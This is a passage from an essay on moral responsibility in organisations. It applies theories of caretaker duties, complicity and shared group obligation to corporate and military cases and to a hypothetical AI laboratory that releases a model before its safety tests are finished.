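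Miller still finds several people to blame. The senior engineer should have reconsidered his conclusion when his colleagues had serious doubts and lives were at stake. Engineers who had doubts should have tried to raise them outside the official channels. The people who set up the approval process failed as caretakers, because it relied on only three engineers, decided safety by majority vote, kept dissent out of the report and allowed no appeal. It also separated the decision about safety from the decision about how many cars to make. The design executive, and possibly the board, probably share this blame for knowingly keeping the process going.

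This is persuasive partly because Miller made the process so bad. After almost any disaster, somebody can think of a rule that would have prevented it, but it doesn't follow that anyone should have thought of the rule beforehand. Miller's partial answer is that the standard of care rises with experience. An airline's managers may have an excuse if a plane crashes through a combination of faults that nobody has seen before, but if another plane crashes for the same reason, at that airline or elsewhere, somebody has probably been careless. This makes the account less dependent on hindsight, but it also implies that a new kind of disaster may be nobody's fault.

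In a variation on the case, Miller gives the name Heroic to the engineer who suspected that the switch was unsafe. From her first suspicions until the first deaths, Heroic repeatedly raises the problem with her superiors and begs the other engineers to reconsider. She writes to members of the board, unaware that a screening system stops her letters, and publishes a blog post about the switch. The company demotes her for "disruptive behavior". Miller thinks Heroic is blameless because she resisted as much as anyone could reasonably expect, although it is harder to say how much less resistance would have been enough. Readers who think Heroic should have done more can imagine an engineer who gives up her job and her life in a public protest, and still fails to stop production.

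Heroic is also not to blame merely for working at a company whose products can kill. Miller points out that we don't generally blame people for making or driving cars, though she would think differently about a manufacturer with a dubious record.

Most employees do far less than Heroic, and many of them are blameless too. On Miller's account, we should not blame an employee who knew nothing about the decision or the procedure behind it, or one who could not influence either. A mailroom worker would probably meet both conditions. A custodian who overheard the board's discussions while cleaning the room would meet only the second, but that is enough to clear him. The first condition needs some qualification, since it would otherwise clear a manager who took care not to find out. Miller's own view that people in organisations must investigate more seems to rule out excusing such a manager.

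Miller replies to the common objection that companies need to be legally liable for what they do. She agrees that they do, but points out that liability can fall on those who are not to blame, as when an insurer pays for a collision that none of its employees caused. Companies also have a lot of money, which is often a good reason to make them pay.

The other objection is that people feel guilty about what their group has done even when they did nothing wrong themselves, as citizens sometimes do about their country's actions. Miller answers that people can feel similar guilt about a relative's crimes, and that others would be wrong to blame them. The feeling may still reflect a duty to help. A director who joins a company after it has caused a disaster should vote to repair the damage, and is to blame if she doesn't.

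### Designing responsibility

Thompson also thinks that a person's duties affect how we should judge her contribution. An oil executive may have done less to cause a spill than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, we can fairly count his failures among the most important causes. Once we have blamed everyone we can for the outcome itself, Thompson suggests asking who designed the organisation, or who failed to redesign it after its faults became visible.

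This question often has no simple answer, because many people design an organisation over many years and some of them have left. Those who knew about a fault may have had no power to fix it, and those who had the power may not have known about it, though Thompson thinks they usually should have. The problem of many hands therefore returns. Thompson proposes that, once investigators have separated individual mistakes from faults in the structure, the organisation should appoint particular people to monitor the structure and to make or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, we will know whom to blame for the next failure, even if many people contribute to it. Thompson notes the irony that his solution adds to the number of people involved.

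Overseers have to be both independent and well informed, which can be hard to combine. People who know an organisation well have usually worked there, and much of what they know comes from friends inside it. Overseers can also have conflicting duties. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the American agency that regulated offshore drilling was also responsible for promoting it. The government later split the agency into three.

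Thompson thinks that looking ahead still requires finding out what individuals did. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame and wrote instead of a "failure of imagination". Thompson objects that such a finding does not show reformers which jobs to change. They need to know who made which decisions and what else those people could have done, even if nobody will be punished.

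Adding more layers of overseers would raise the question of who watches the people at the top. Thompson's example of a better design is a proposal for the agencies that rated risky securities before the financial crisis. The banks that sold the securities chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that gave honest but unwelcome ratings could expect to lose business. Under the proposal, an independent board would have chosen the agency for each new security. This would have removed the agencies' reason to do their work badly, without the board having to repeat that work. The US Senate adopted the proposal, but Congress left it out of the final law.

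### A standard that varies with rank

Skerker (2013), in *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations*, wants a standard that can distinguish between members of large organisations such as armies. He judges people by whether they had the power to refrain, whether they intended the outcome and whether they knew it was likely. He thinks organisations can have intentions of their own, but an individualist can reject this and still use his standard for individuals.

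Skerker identifies a person's individual contribution by discounting whatever anyone else in the same job would have done. This leaves how the person interpreted and pursued the organisation's aims. Senior people usually have more individual responsibility of this kind, because their jobs leave more to their discretion.

Suppose a general orders his troops to take a valley. A colonel decides this means taking a town the general would have left alone, and a squad further down the chain of command enters a booby-trapped building. Skerker thinks it would be odd to hold the general responsible for a raid he neither planned nor ordered. The general is responsible for the order to take the valley, and we should compare that order with those other generals would have given.

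A leader's share of responsibility for what his subordinates do depends on the kind of order he gives. If he gives a good order to people he has trained properly, he is not to blame for crimes they commit while carrying it out. If he orders a massacre, he shares responsibility for all the killing that follows from the order. If he gives an order such as "silence dissent in that town", his subordinates must choose the means, and Skerker thinks he is then nearly as culpable as they are for what they do. If he orders people to do something they have not been trained to do, he is more culpable than they are, because he was better placed to know their limits.

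If every general is careless about civilians, comparing a general with others in the same job implies that an equally careless one adds nothing of his own. Skerker says that whether a role is morally permissible is a separate question, but we can't answer it by looking at how people in that role usually behave. Miller's account is better here because it gives a caretaker a duty to change bad rules, however common they are.

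### Named individuals in law

American law has a version of this idea. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, courts can convict managers of some public health offences because of the positions they hold. The best-known case is United States v. Park (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse where the company stored food, and found more when they returned a few months later. Park said he had asked about the problem and that his staff had told him the local manager was dealing with it.

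The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he had knowingly done wrong. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. He was fined $50 on each of five counts.

The doctrine is stricter than Miller's account, because prosecutors do not have to show separately that an officer was careless. But Park may be to blame on her account as well. Inspectors had found similar conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse in 1970, so he already had reason to doubt that his subordinates were keeping the food safe.

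The British rules for banks are closer to a test of care. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016, after the financial crisis damaged confidence in regulation. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the regime aims to protect consumers, strengthen markets and make financial firms sounder by holding individuals accountable. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. One conduct rule requires senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the business they are responsible for complies with the regulators' requirements.

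The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, applied this rule to TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 TSB moved to a new computer system built by the IT arm of its Spanish owner. Online, telephone and mobile banking failed, all 550 branches had problems, and the bank took at least eight months to fix everything.

Five years later the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), he had relied too much on a letter from the contractor expressing confidence that the system was ready. Some tests were still unfinished when the contractor wrote it, and it referred to assurances from other suppliers, which partly described what they hoped to do. Abarca did not check whether the contractor had examined those assurances critically, or make sure that TSB formally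 reassessed the contractor after earlier, smaller transfers had gone badly. The letter was not in the board's papers, and TSB's directors, like those of the car company, depended on an assurance from one executive.

The PRA set the fine at £116,600, 15% of Abarca's annual income, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been reckless or dishonest. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) describes this as the first action for breach of the conduct rules specific to senior managers. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that the regulators had already fined the Barclays chief executive Jes Staley more than £642,000 in 2018.

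Such penalties are rare. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, had opened 68 investigations since 2017 but issued final notices to only two people, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. The FCA has also reported that, of 30 investigations into senior managers it closed between 2022 and 2024, two led to a fine or public censure and 28 to no formal action. These numbers are small for a regime that, by the FCA's count, covered about 48,000 firms besides banks and insurers from December 2019. Activity has since increased somewhat. The law firm Ashurst counted seven new cases against senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them against chief executives.

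This record is hard to interpret. Managers may have become more careful because they fear punishment, or regulators may struggle to prove that someone's steps were unreasonable. In either case, naming a responsible person in advance has not made it easy to show afterwards that she was at fault.

The government and the regulators now want to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individuals accountable. In April 2026 the government announced that it would remove the certification rules from legislation and leave any replacement to the regulators. These rules cover staff who rank below the senior managers but whose jobs could still cause significant harm, and some firms complained about having to carry out thousands of assessments every year. A small minority of respondents to the consultation wanted to keep the rules because they make people below the top accountable. Miller's account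 gives this minority some support, since she holds that people at that level also owe extra care. The government also intends to let firms appoint some senior managers without the regulators' prior approval.

Most of the regulators' smaller changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026). Firms now have 12 weeks to apply for approval of a new senior manager, rather than 12 weeks to obtain it, and the manager can do the job until the regulators decide. The law firm HFW (2026) notes that the senior managers' conduct rules apply to people who hold such a post temporarily, so someone can still be bound by its duties during a vacancy.

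### Heavy duties, absent authors and scapegoats

A manager who investigated every doubt, studied the disasters of other companies and rewrote every bad rule would have little time for anything else. Miller limits these duties to what we can reasonably expect of a person in that position, and deciding what that is takes a good deal of judgment. In the TSB case, at least, the demand was modest. The PRA expected Abarca only to question an assurance on which the whole bank depended, not to foresee every fault in the new system.

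Skerker raises a related worry about theories that make members answerable for whatever their organisation does. Even good organisations sometimes do serious harm, so under these theories a conscientious person could avoid blame only by joining none. Miller's account avoids this consequence, because a member who meets her duties is blameless even if the organisation does something terrible. People who find the duties of a senior post too heavy can turn it down, although this may leave such posts to people who worry less about those duties.

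Those who wrote a bad rule may have retired or died by the time it does any harm. They may still be to blame if they should have seen the danger, and so may any successors who knew about it and kept the rule. But sometimes the people who wrote the rule could not have foreseen the problem, and their successors had no reason to look for it. Thompson's overseers cannot be blamed for a first failure if nobody had yet appointed them. Miller says that the lack of an overseer may itself be the fault of someone who should have seen the need for one. If nobody should have seen that need, her account implies that nobody is to blame.

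Naming an officer also makes it easier to turn her into a scapegoat. Several TSB executives developed the move to the new system, the board oversaw it, and Abarca shared responsibility for the rules on outside contractors with another senior manager. The PRA's case against him seems fair because it was limited to checks that were his job, and the PRA did not claim that his failings alone had caused the breakdown. The regulators also fined TSB £48.65 million, as Credit Connect's *Former TSB Executive fined over Senior Manager conduct rule breach* (2023) reports. It would be unfair to infer from the fine on Abarca that everyone else at the bank had done their job.

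Some respondents to the UK government's consultation warned that cutting the number of named posts too far could put disproportionate responsibility on the remaining post-holders. Everyone else may also make less effort. Miller objects to blaming "the collective" because each member may then expect someone else to act, and members may likewise expect a named officer to act. Naming people works only if it gives them extra duties and everyone else keeps theirs.

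### The board, the committee and the engineers

In the laboratory example, the four committee members who voted yes are the most clearly to blame for the release. They knew that a third of the tests were missing, and their job was to decide whether to go ahead. On Skerker's view, each of them is fully responsible if she wanted the release and used all the power she had to bring it about. He would not divide the responsibility into quarters. E had the same knowledge and authority but voted no. She still did much less than Heroic.

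The board ranks higher than the committee but may have known less about this release. It is responsible mainly as a caretaker. Besides setting the safety budget, it could presumably have barred releases until testing was complete, or given the safety team a right of appeal. If it knew that three votes were enough to release a model with tests missing and did not change the rule, it shares the blame. If it had also set a deadline that left no time for the tests, the deadline would have been a negligent order in Skerker's sense, and the board might be more to blame than the committee.

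The engineers fall at different points on the lower part of the scale. Those who did not know that tests were missing, and whose work gave them no reason to ask, meet Miller's condition about knowledge. Others may have known but had no way to influence the committee or its rules, and they are blameless too. A senior engineer who knew about the gap and whom the committee listened to is in a different position, because she could at least have raised the matter before the vote. The safety team probably knew the most about what the missing tests might reveal, but had no vote, so its duty was to make sure that the voting members understood the risk.

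This ranking does not cover the rivals' decision to shorten their own testing, because nobody at the laboratory had authority over the other two companies. On an account based on positions, the industry has no caretaker unless a regulator or some other body has taken on that role.

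## Responsibility for taking part in what others do

Under an account based on positions, most of the example laboratory's 200 engineers are not responsible for the release, because they had no power over the vote. But they built a model together so that the company could release it, and this seems to tie them to the release more closely than someone who only read about it. The philosophers Christopher Kutz and Seumas Miller (not the Erin Miller who wrote about moral care) explain this tie by each person's part in a joint undertaking. Neither account requires the company to be an agent.

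### The bombing of Dresden

Kutz starts from two assumptions that most of us learn as children. As *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* sets them out, a person is accountable for a harm only if she made a difference to it, and only if she could have controlled whether it occurred. Pekka Mäkelä's *Collective Responsibility: Against Collectivism* (2013) lists a third, that nobody is accountable for harm that another person causes unless she induced or forced him to cause it. Kutz thinks these assumptions fail for much of what people do in large groups, though they work well enough for a case like a broken window.

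Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which started a firestorm that suffocated people in their shelters. According to the figures he uses, 8,000 crewmen flew in 1,000 planes, thousands of other people planned and supported the raid, and 35,000 civilians died. A commission that the city set up in 2004 later put the death toll at 25,000 (Wagener 2018, *Dresden 1945*). Kutz regards the raid as militarily useless. People have disputed this since the war, but the example would work for any raid that was wrong.

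Suppose that 999 planes would have killed just as many people as 1,000. Each of the 8,000 crewmen can then truthfully say that he made no difference to the deaths and could not have prevented them. If, as is ordinarily assumed, people are accountable only for harm they made a difference to and could have prevented, none of the crewmen is accountable for the firestorm.

For groups, Kutz replaces those assumptions with what he calls the complicity principle, which holds that a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally participates in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. She is accountable for the wrong or harm they do together, whatever difference she made to it.

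This account depends on what it means to participate intentionally. Suppose two programmers write the same piece of code. The first writes it for fun and puts it online, where the laboratory finds it and uses it. The second works for the laboratory and writes it as her part of building the model. Both pieces of code could contribute equally, but only the second programmer has a participatory intention. She can have this intention without the laboratory having a mind of its own. For Kutz, people act together when they act on participatory intentions that overlap, meaning that they concern the same project.

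Kutz argues that an intention to do one's own small part can make one accountable for the whole, because participants treat the group's act as their own project. A navigator over Dresden read his map so that the planes would reach the city and bomb it. The bombing was as much the point of his work as of the pilot's, and if asked what he was doing, he would not have said that he was reading a map.

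The principle is also useful for wrongs that no individual could commit alone. In *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, Lawson (2011) gives the example of genocide, which seems to be a different wrong from the murders that make it up. Each killer is guilty of murder, but it is unclear how to blame him for the genocide. Lawson starts from Kutz's principle to address this problem. The laboratory's release is similar only in that no engineer or committee member could have released the model alone.

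*Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000), holds that a participatory intention is enough to make a person accountable in some form. The form depends on how she and the people judging her are related to the harm. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that nobody should accuse an individual wartime crewman of homicide, but that he ought to feel regret, remember what happened and examine his own part in it. We wouldn't expect this of someone who spent the war at home in Iowa. People who directly cause a harm are accountable for causing it as well as for their complicity.

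### Seumas Miller's joint actions

Seumas Miller starts from individuals' ends rather than from a special kind of intention. When two people carry a sofa upstairs, each has the end of getting it there, and each does her part believing that the other is doing his. They share this end in the sense that each of them has it, and the pair is not a third party that also has it.

On this view, an organisation consists of layers of such joint actions. At the laboratory, one group of engineers prepares the data, another trains the model, and the safety team tests it. Each group's work is a joint action with its own end. Their results are parts of a larger joint action that produces a finished model, which the committee then releases by a vote. However many layers there are, each consists only of people acting for ends they have.

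The vote fits this account too, even though E did not want what the others wanted. All five members shared the aim that the majority's choice should stand, since otherwise they would have had little reason to vote. They therefore decided jointly, though only four of them acted to bring about the release.

Mäkelä, who wrote an article on this subject with Seumas Miller, says they hold each member individually responsible for the outcome of the joint action, but jointly with the others. As with Zimmerman's boulder-pushers, nobody bears only a fraction of the responsibility, but someone who voted yes is responsible for the release only as one of several people who acted together. Mäkelä calls his individualism weak because he accepts that collectives exist. He claims that only human beings qualify as moral agents, and that even if an organisation is an agent of some kind, the way it is put together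 would make it unfair to hold it morally responsible in its own right.

### Complicity without contribution

Suppose one of the 200 engineers worked on a component that her colleagues dropped before they finished the model. She intended to do her part as much as anyone did. On Kutz's principle, she is accountable for the release along with the rest, because her accountability does not depend on the difference she made. This result is harder to reach from Seumas Miller's account. If a joint action consists of what people do to bring about their common end, and her work did nothing to bring it about, then she tried to take part but failed.

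In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) rejects the idea that someone can be complicit in a wrong without causally contributing to it. He distinguishes principals, who commit a wrong themselves, from accomplices, who make a difference to the world through principals. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death, but the hitman is the killer. A father who goes away for a month and leaves his small child locked in without food has killed her. If he instead fails to stop someone else from poisoning her, he is at most an accomplice.

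On Gardner's account, someone can be an accomplice even if the principal did not need the help. If a burglar breaks in with borrowed tools, the lender is an accomplice even if the burglar could have got in some other way, because the tools helped. If they had not helped, the lender would only have tried to assist. That may also be wrong, but it would not make him an accomplice, just as shooting at someone and missing does not make a man a murderer.

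Legal systems differ on this. Gardner reads English law as supporting his view, while the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, also treats people who merely attempt to aid a crime as complicit. In the New Zealand case of Larkin v. Police, a man at a party overheard others discussing a burglary at a liquor store. Without telling them, he went to stand watch outside, and he ran when someone else shouted that the police were coming. The court found that the burglary was already over when he arrived, so it convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. But suppose he had arrived in time and another lookout had still shouted first. Kutz would call him complicit because he had attached himself to the crime by standing ready to help, while Gardner would consider him a failed helper.

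The Dresden example supports Kutz less than it appears to. It shows that no crewman was pivotal, but each could still be a cause on the NESS test, like the committee's four yes-voters. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, uses another broad notion, on which a person is causally involved in an event if, without her behaviour, it would not have happened in exactly the same way or at exactly the same time. Every crew that dropped bombs was causally involved in this sense. Each man's contribution is also not obviously tiny, since dividing 25,000 deaths equally among 8,000 crewmen gives about three deaths each.

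We need a case that separates intention from causation, such as a crew whose bombs jammed and who did nothing else to help the raid. Most people would blame them for setting out to bomb the city. Blaming them for the deaths is harder to justify, because nothing they chose to do helps explain why anyone died. Gardner seems to be right about this. But the disagreement matters less inside a company than one might expect, because even work that colleagues throw away usually contributes something, if only by showing them what to avoid.

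### Grading complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin take a position between the two. They hold that complicity must be causal, but that an act that could have contributed is enough. A second assassin who waits in case the first one misses is complicit even if he never fires. Larkin would have been complicit too if he had arrived in time, and the engineer whose component went unused might also be complicit.

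In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) also drop Kutz's requirement about intention. They argue that a person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose or acting with him, as long as the person contributes knowingly. Those who do join in, like the getaway driver in a bank robbery, are co-principals rather than mere accomplices. The summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* applies this distinction to technology. Consultants who install a database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals, whereas a researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm only contributes to the harm others later do with it, and may not be to blame.

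How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on four things: how bad the main wrong was, how responsible she was for her own act, how much the act contributed and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin combine them in a formula, which the summary gives as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A person's responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew that what she contributed to was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero for responsibility, so his blame is also zero. A person's contribution depends on how essential her act was, how close it was to the harm, whether anyone could still reverse it, and whether she made the plan or merely went along with it.

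The scores in this example are invented and run from 0 to 1. Releasing the undertested model has a badness of 0.5. One of the yes-voters knew what she was doing (responsibility 1), contributed a great deal (0.8) and was fairly keen to release the model early (shared purpose 0.5). Her blame is 0.4 + 0.5, or 0.9. An engineer who knew about the missing tests and was just as keen, but contributed only 0.1, gets 0.05 + 0.5, or 0.55. If she had done the same work but privately thought the early release was a mistake, her shared purpose would be 0 and her blame would fall to 0.05.

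This gives a private opinion a very large effect on blame. The second half of the formula also leaves out badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's. Different numbers would change the gap between the two engineers, and the formula includes no rule for choosing them. The list of factors is more useful than the arithmetic, because we can use it to decide what to ask about an engineer who took part.

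### Four people at the laboratory

For A, who voted yes, it makes little difference which account we use. A intended to do his part in releasing the model, had the release as his end, and helped to cause it. Kutz reaches this conclusion without counting trios of votes, so the size of the majority has no effect on it. E is more awkward for him. She voted against this release, but she sat on a committee whose work was to release models, and she may have intended to do her part in that. (Whether her dissent clears her is a separate matter.)

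Kutz's principle works best for the engineers. The measures of causal contribution depended on how many engineers were needed to build the model. For Kutz that number does not matter, because every engineer who built the model for release intended to take part in releasing it. But this puts all 200 over the threshold, including those who had no idea that any tests were missing. Such an engineer took part in releasing a model, but it is much less clear that she took part in releasing a badly tested one. Kutz discusses participants who fail or refuse to see what their work contributes to, and to tell the two apart we need to know what each participant could have found out.

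A researcher might have joined the safety team to make the company's models less dangerous. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* discusses a journalist who travels with a military unit in Iraq and is present when it kills a civilian. She is with the soldiers, but not to do a soldier's work, and it is hard to say whether she belongs to the group. The safety researcher is more involved than the journalist because her tests are a step towards release. If the committee was reassured because the tests already run had found nothing alarming, her careful work helped it to skip the rest.

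On Kutz's account, she still participates in the project despite her good motive, because a participatory intention concerns what she is doing and not why. Seumas Miller's account is more favourable to her, because her end was a properly tested model and the committee's decision defeated that end. Lepora and Goodin would ask whether she knew that her results would make an early release easier. Even if she did, they allow that contributing to a wrong can be the lesser evil, as when aid workers supply a warlord because people will otherwise starve. But they insist that it is still an evil, even when the contributor's intentions are pure. Whether the good she does is reason enough to take the job is a separate question.

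The caterer who brings lunch to the laboratory intends to feed people, and would bring the same sandwiches to a law firm. She has no part in the release on any of these accounts, unless we count even providing lunch as a cause. Suppose the company also employs its own cook, who wears the company's T-shirt and tells his friends that "we" are building a new model. He seems to intend to do his part in the project, so Kutz's principle implicates him and not the caterer, although they make the same lunch. Kutz can reply that being implicated may call for only the slightest response. That is probably true of the cook, but then we learn very little about him from the principle.

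### Remote staff and reluctant staff

The cook's case is part of a wider difficulty, because who takes part in a project depends on how we describe it. If the project is running the company, everyone on the payroll takes part, including an accountant and a team abroad that maintains an older product. If it is releasing this model, a few hundred people do. If it is releasing this model with a third of its tests missing, perhaps only four do. Kutz's principle makes people accountable for the projects they join, but it does not specify which description to use. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* extends this accountability to someone who buys shares in a company whose negligence kills people, even if he had no reason to know about it. That seems too harsh if accountability means blame.

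A weaker category may suit such people better. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) apply the scholar Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subject" to AI researchers whose field helps to produce weapons. An implicated subject contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without having started it or controlling it. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia use the term to ask what each researcher could change, not to assign guilt, and they expect more of a tenured professor than of a student on a visa. The laboratory's accountant might be implicated in this sense, and might have reason to speak up, without being to blame for the release.

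Responsibility based on participation can also cover too few people. An engineer might think the whole enterprise is foolish and work there only for the salary. If taking part requires having the group's end as one's own, he seems not to be taking part. Seumas Miller could say that the engineer does have that end, as a means to being paid, and Kutz could say that one can intend to do one's part in a project one despises. Both replies are plausible if the engineer admits what he is helping with, but weaker if he has trained himself to think only about the file in front of him.

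*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers a different basis for counting the reluctant engineer as complicit. A person may be complicit because his professional role depends on the principles that make up the organisation he works in. The engineer's job exists only because the company builds models, whatever he thinks about while he does it. On this view, people can't avoid complicity by being detached from their work, but the accountant is complicit too, since her role also depends on the company. Lepora and Goodin's test of knowing contribution is better here, because it includes the engineer if he knew about the missing tests and excludes the accountant if she did not.

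Side effects are harder to explain by shared aims. The board's members wanted to share out the company's computers, and none of them aimed to underfund safety work, but it got too few. An account based on shared aims does not obviously cover a result that nobody aimed at. Kutz's principle covers more, because it includes the harm a group causes as well as the wrong it sets out to do. But it would be unfair to hold participants responsible for every accident that follows from a joint project, so we have to add Thompson's condition that they should have expected the result. The directors easily meet this condition, because the safety team had told them what it needed.

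### Rivals without a joint project

Acceleration is the hard case for any account of this kind. The engineers at the laboratory and its two rival companies intend to do their part in building their own employer's model. None of them intends to do her part in making the industry test less. The three companies have agreed to nothing, which makes their so-called race different from an ordinary one, where the runners agree to hold a race and cooperate by keeping to the rules. There is therefore no joint act for the companies' members to have taken part in.

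*Christopher Kutz on Complicity* has an example that fits them better. Everyone drives too fast on the Washington Beltway, a motorway around the American capital, and somebody dies there at least once a day. The average driver makes the road no more dangerous than it would be without her, and if she alone slowed down she would make it slightly worse. Thousands of people are doing the same thing at the same time and each knows about the others, but they aren't doing it together. It is unclear whether a driver who keeps up with the traffic at 70 miles an hour is complicit in the deaths. (Whether people can share blame without acting jointly is the concern of a different account.)

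Lepora and Goodin's view gives a partial answer, because it doesn't require the accomplice to join in. If the committee members knew that an early release would push the rivals to cut their own testing, they knowingly contributed to what the rivals then did. Gardner likewise holds that, when deciding what to do, we have to consider what other people will do as a result. On these views A could be a principal in his own company's release and an accomplice in the next company's.

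This goes too far without some limit. A butcher who lowers his prices may know that a struggling competitor will be tempted to sell bad meat, but few people would call the butcher an accomplice if the competitor did so. Gardner suggests one limit when he observes that people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. The rivals' managers were much better placed than A to keep their own tests running. Still, A could have avoided adding to the pressure on them simply by doing his own job properly, whereas the butcher did nothing wrong.

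A supporter of Kutz or Seumas Miller can reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. The laboratory's members did have one joint project, releasing their own model, and they can answer for its foreseeable side effects just as the directors can answer for the shortage of computers. If any competent committee would have expected the rivals to hurry, the laboratory's members together brought about that hurrying. The senior people who could foresee it have more to answer for than an engineer who never thought about competitors.

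The reply works only for the acceleration that this release caused. It does not show that A is answerable for the industry's whole decline in testing, most of which other people may have produced through other projects. And if both rivals would have shortened their tests whatever the laboratory did, its members can say, like the Dresden crewmen, that they made no difference. Unlike the crewmen, they share no project with the people at the other companies.

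## Shared blame in groups that are not agents

Kutz and Seumas Miller explain why people who act together share responsibility for what they do. But we also blame people for failing to act together. In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether strangers who happen to be in the same place can be to blame as a group for such a failure, even though they have no common project and no way of making decisions together.

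### Strangers in a subway car

In Held's example, a handful of passengers in a subway car watch a man beating someone up. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid 2016) changes the case so that the attacker is too strong for any one passenger but any two could stop him together, and nobody intervenes.

On Held's account, people are responsible only if they have some awareness of what they are doing. Someone who rings a doorbell, not knowing that it is wired to a bomb, is not responsible for the resulting deaths. The passengers meet this condition because they can all see the attack. Held concluded that they are responsible for failing to act as a group, and that each of them is therefore responsible for it, perhaps to different degrees. She allowed that in some cases the members might be responsible only for failing to organise themselves, and none of them for the failure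 to carry out a rescue.

Schmid finds both answers unsatisfactory. It is odd to hold each passenger responsible for not subduing a man none of them could have subdued alone. It is fair to blame each of them for not trying to organise the others, but this doesn't explain the missing rescue. Schmid then imagines a passenger who calls the police and begs the others to help, but they avoid her eye. She belongs to the group that failed, since they should have acted with her. But she did nothing wrong, so the group's responsibility can't simply pass to every member.

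Schmid's own solution is that people can be aware, but only together, of an action or a failure as "ours". If the passengers are jointly aware of the attack and one of them refuses to help, the failure belongs to the group but the blame passes to the one who refused. Schmid insists that this awareness belongs to the individuals, not to a further mind above them. Many individualists would still prefer an explanation that doesn't rely on joint awareness.

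### Three adults, fifteen children and a lifeboat

In *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson (2019) offers such an explanation. He imagines three adults on a beach where fifteen children are playing on air mattresses. Three of the children came with a parent, and the other twelve live nearby. The wind suddenly turns and starts blowing all the children out to sea. Each adult can catch one child if she starts swimming at once. Any two adults could instead drag a lifeboat into the water and pick up all fifteen. All three adults quickly realise this.

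It seems clear that the three adults ought to save all the children. It is less clear what each of them ought to do, because that depends on the other two. If all three are willing, no particular adult has to help, since the other two would manage without her. If only one is willing, she can't help save all the children because nobody will row with her, but each of the other two could help and ought to.

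Suppose that all three adults are unwilling. In Björnsson's version, they are secret racists who don't care about the other twelve children because of those children's skin colour. No adult can help save all the children, because the other two would refuse, so none has an individual duty to do it. But the three can hardly escape their duty by being unwilling, so Björnsson concludes that the duty belongs to them together.

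If we replaced this duty with three conditional ones, each adult would have a duty to help if her help would make a difference. But when all three are unwilling, none would break her conditional duty by saving only her own child, because her help would have made no difference. A woman alone on the beach would have the same conditional duty, and nobody thinks she ought to save fifteen children when she can reach only one.

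Blame follows the same pattern. If the three unwilling adults save their own children and leave the other twelve, Björnsson thinks they are to blame for not saving all the children. They could easily have done so, and they failed because they did not care enough. But he denies that any of them is individually to blame for this.

In another variant the boat looks leaky, and an adult who tries it may lose her only chance of reaching her own child. An attempt would have succeeded, but the adults cannot know this. Here the group has no duty to save all the children and is not to blame for saving only three, because even a very conscientious parent might have swum out to her own child. The demands we can make of a group therefore seem to depend on what we can ask of its members.

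In the last variant, only one adult is a racist, and the other two have convincing but misleading evidence that the boat leaks. The adults again leave twelve children behind. Björnsson thinks we can't blame the three of them for this, because two have excellent excuses. He also thinks we can't blame the racist for the failure to save the children, since she could not have persuaded the other two to row, but she is still to blame for her indifference and for not trying.

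### Björnsson's two formulas

Björnsson sums up these judgments in two formulas. According to the first, a group ought to do something if and only if it is morally important that the group do it and the members' caring as morality can demand of them would ensure, in a normal way, that the group did it.

The first condition leaves open what is morally important and why, so followers of very different moral theories can accept it. The second condition takes more explaining:

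- *Caring* is a disposition to pick up information about what would protect or promote something important, and to be moved by it when an opportunity arises. It resembles the moral care that Erin Miller describes, and a person can have it while thinking about something else.
- *As morality can demand* sets a limit. A parent may give special weight to her own child, which is why the leaky boat removes the group's duty. The formula does not settle how much care morality demands in general.
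- *Ensured* means that proper care would rule out the relevant alternatives. It need not be what actually produces the result. A locked door ensures that nobody comes in, even on a night when nobody tries the handle.
- *In a normal way* excludes luck. Suppose the lifeboat is stuck and the adults' only idea is to hit its rusty support with an iron rod. This would not free the boat, but the noise would happen to attract a coast guard crew hidden behind a rock. The adults ought to try to free the boat, but they have no duty to save the children, because they could do so only by accident.

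We also have to decide who belongs to the group. If everyone in the world cared enough, the children would be safe, because the three adults would care enough too. It doesn't follow that everyone had a duty to save them. Björnsson's rough rule is that the group consists of those who would help produce the result if they all cared properly.

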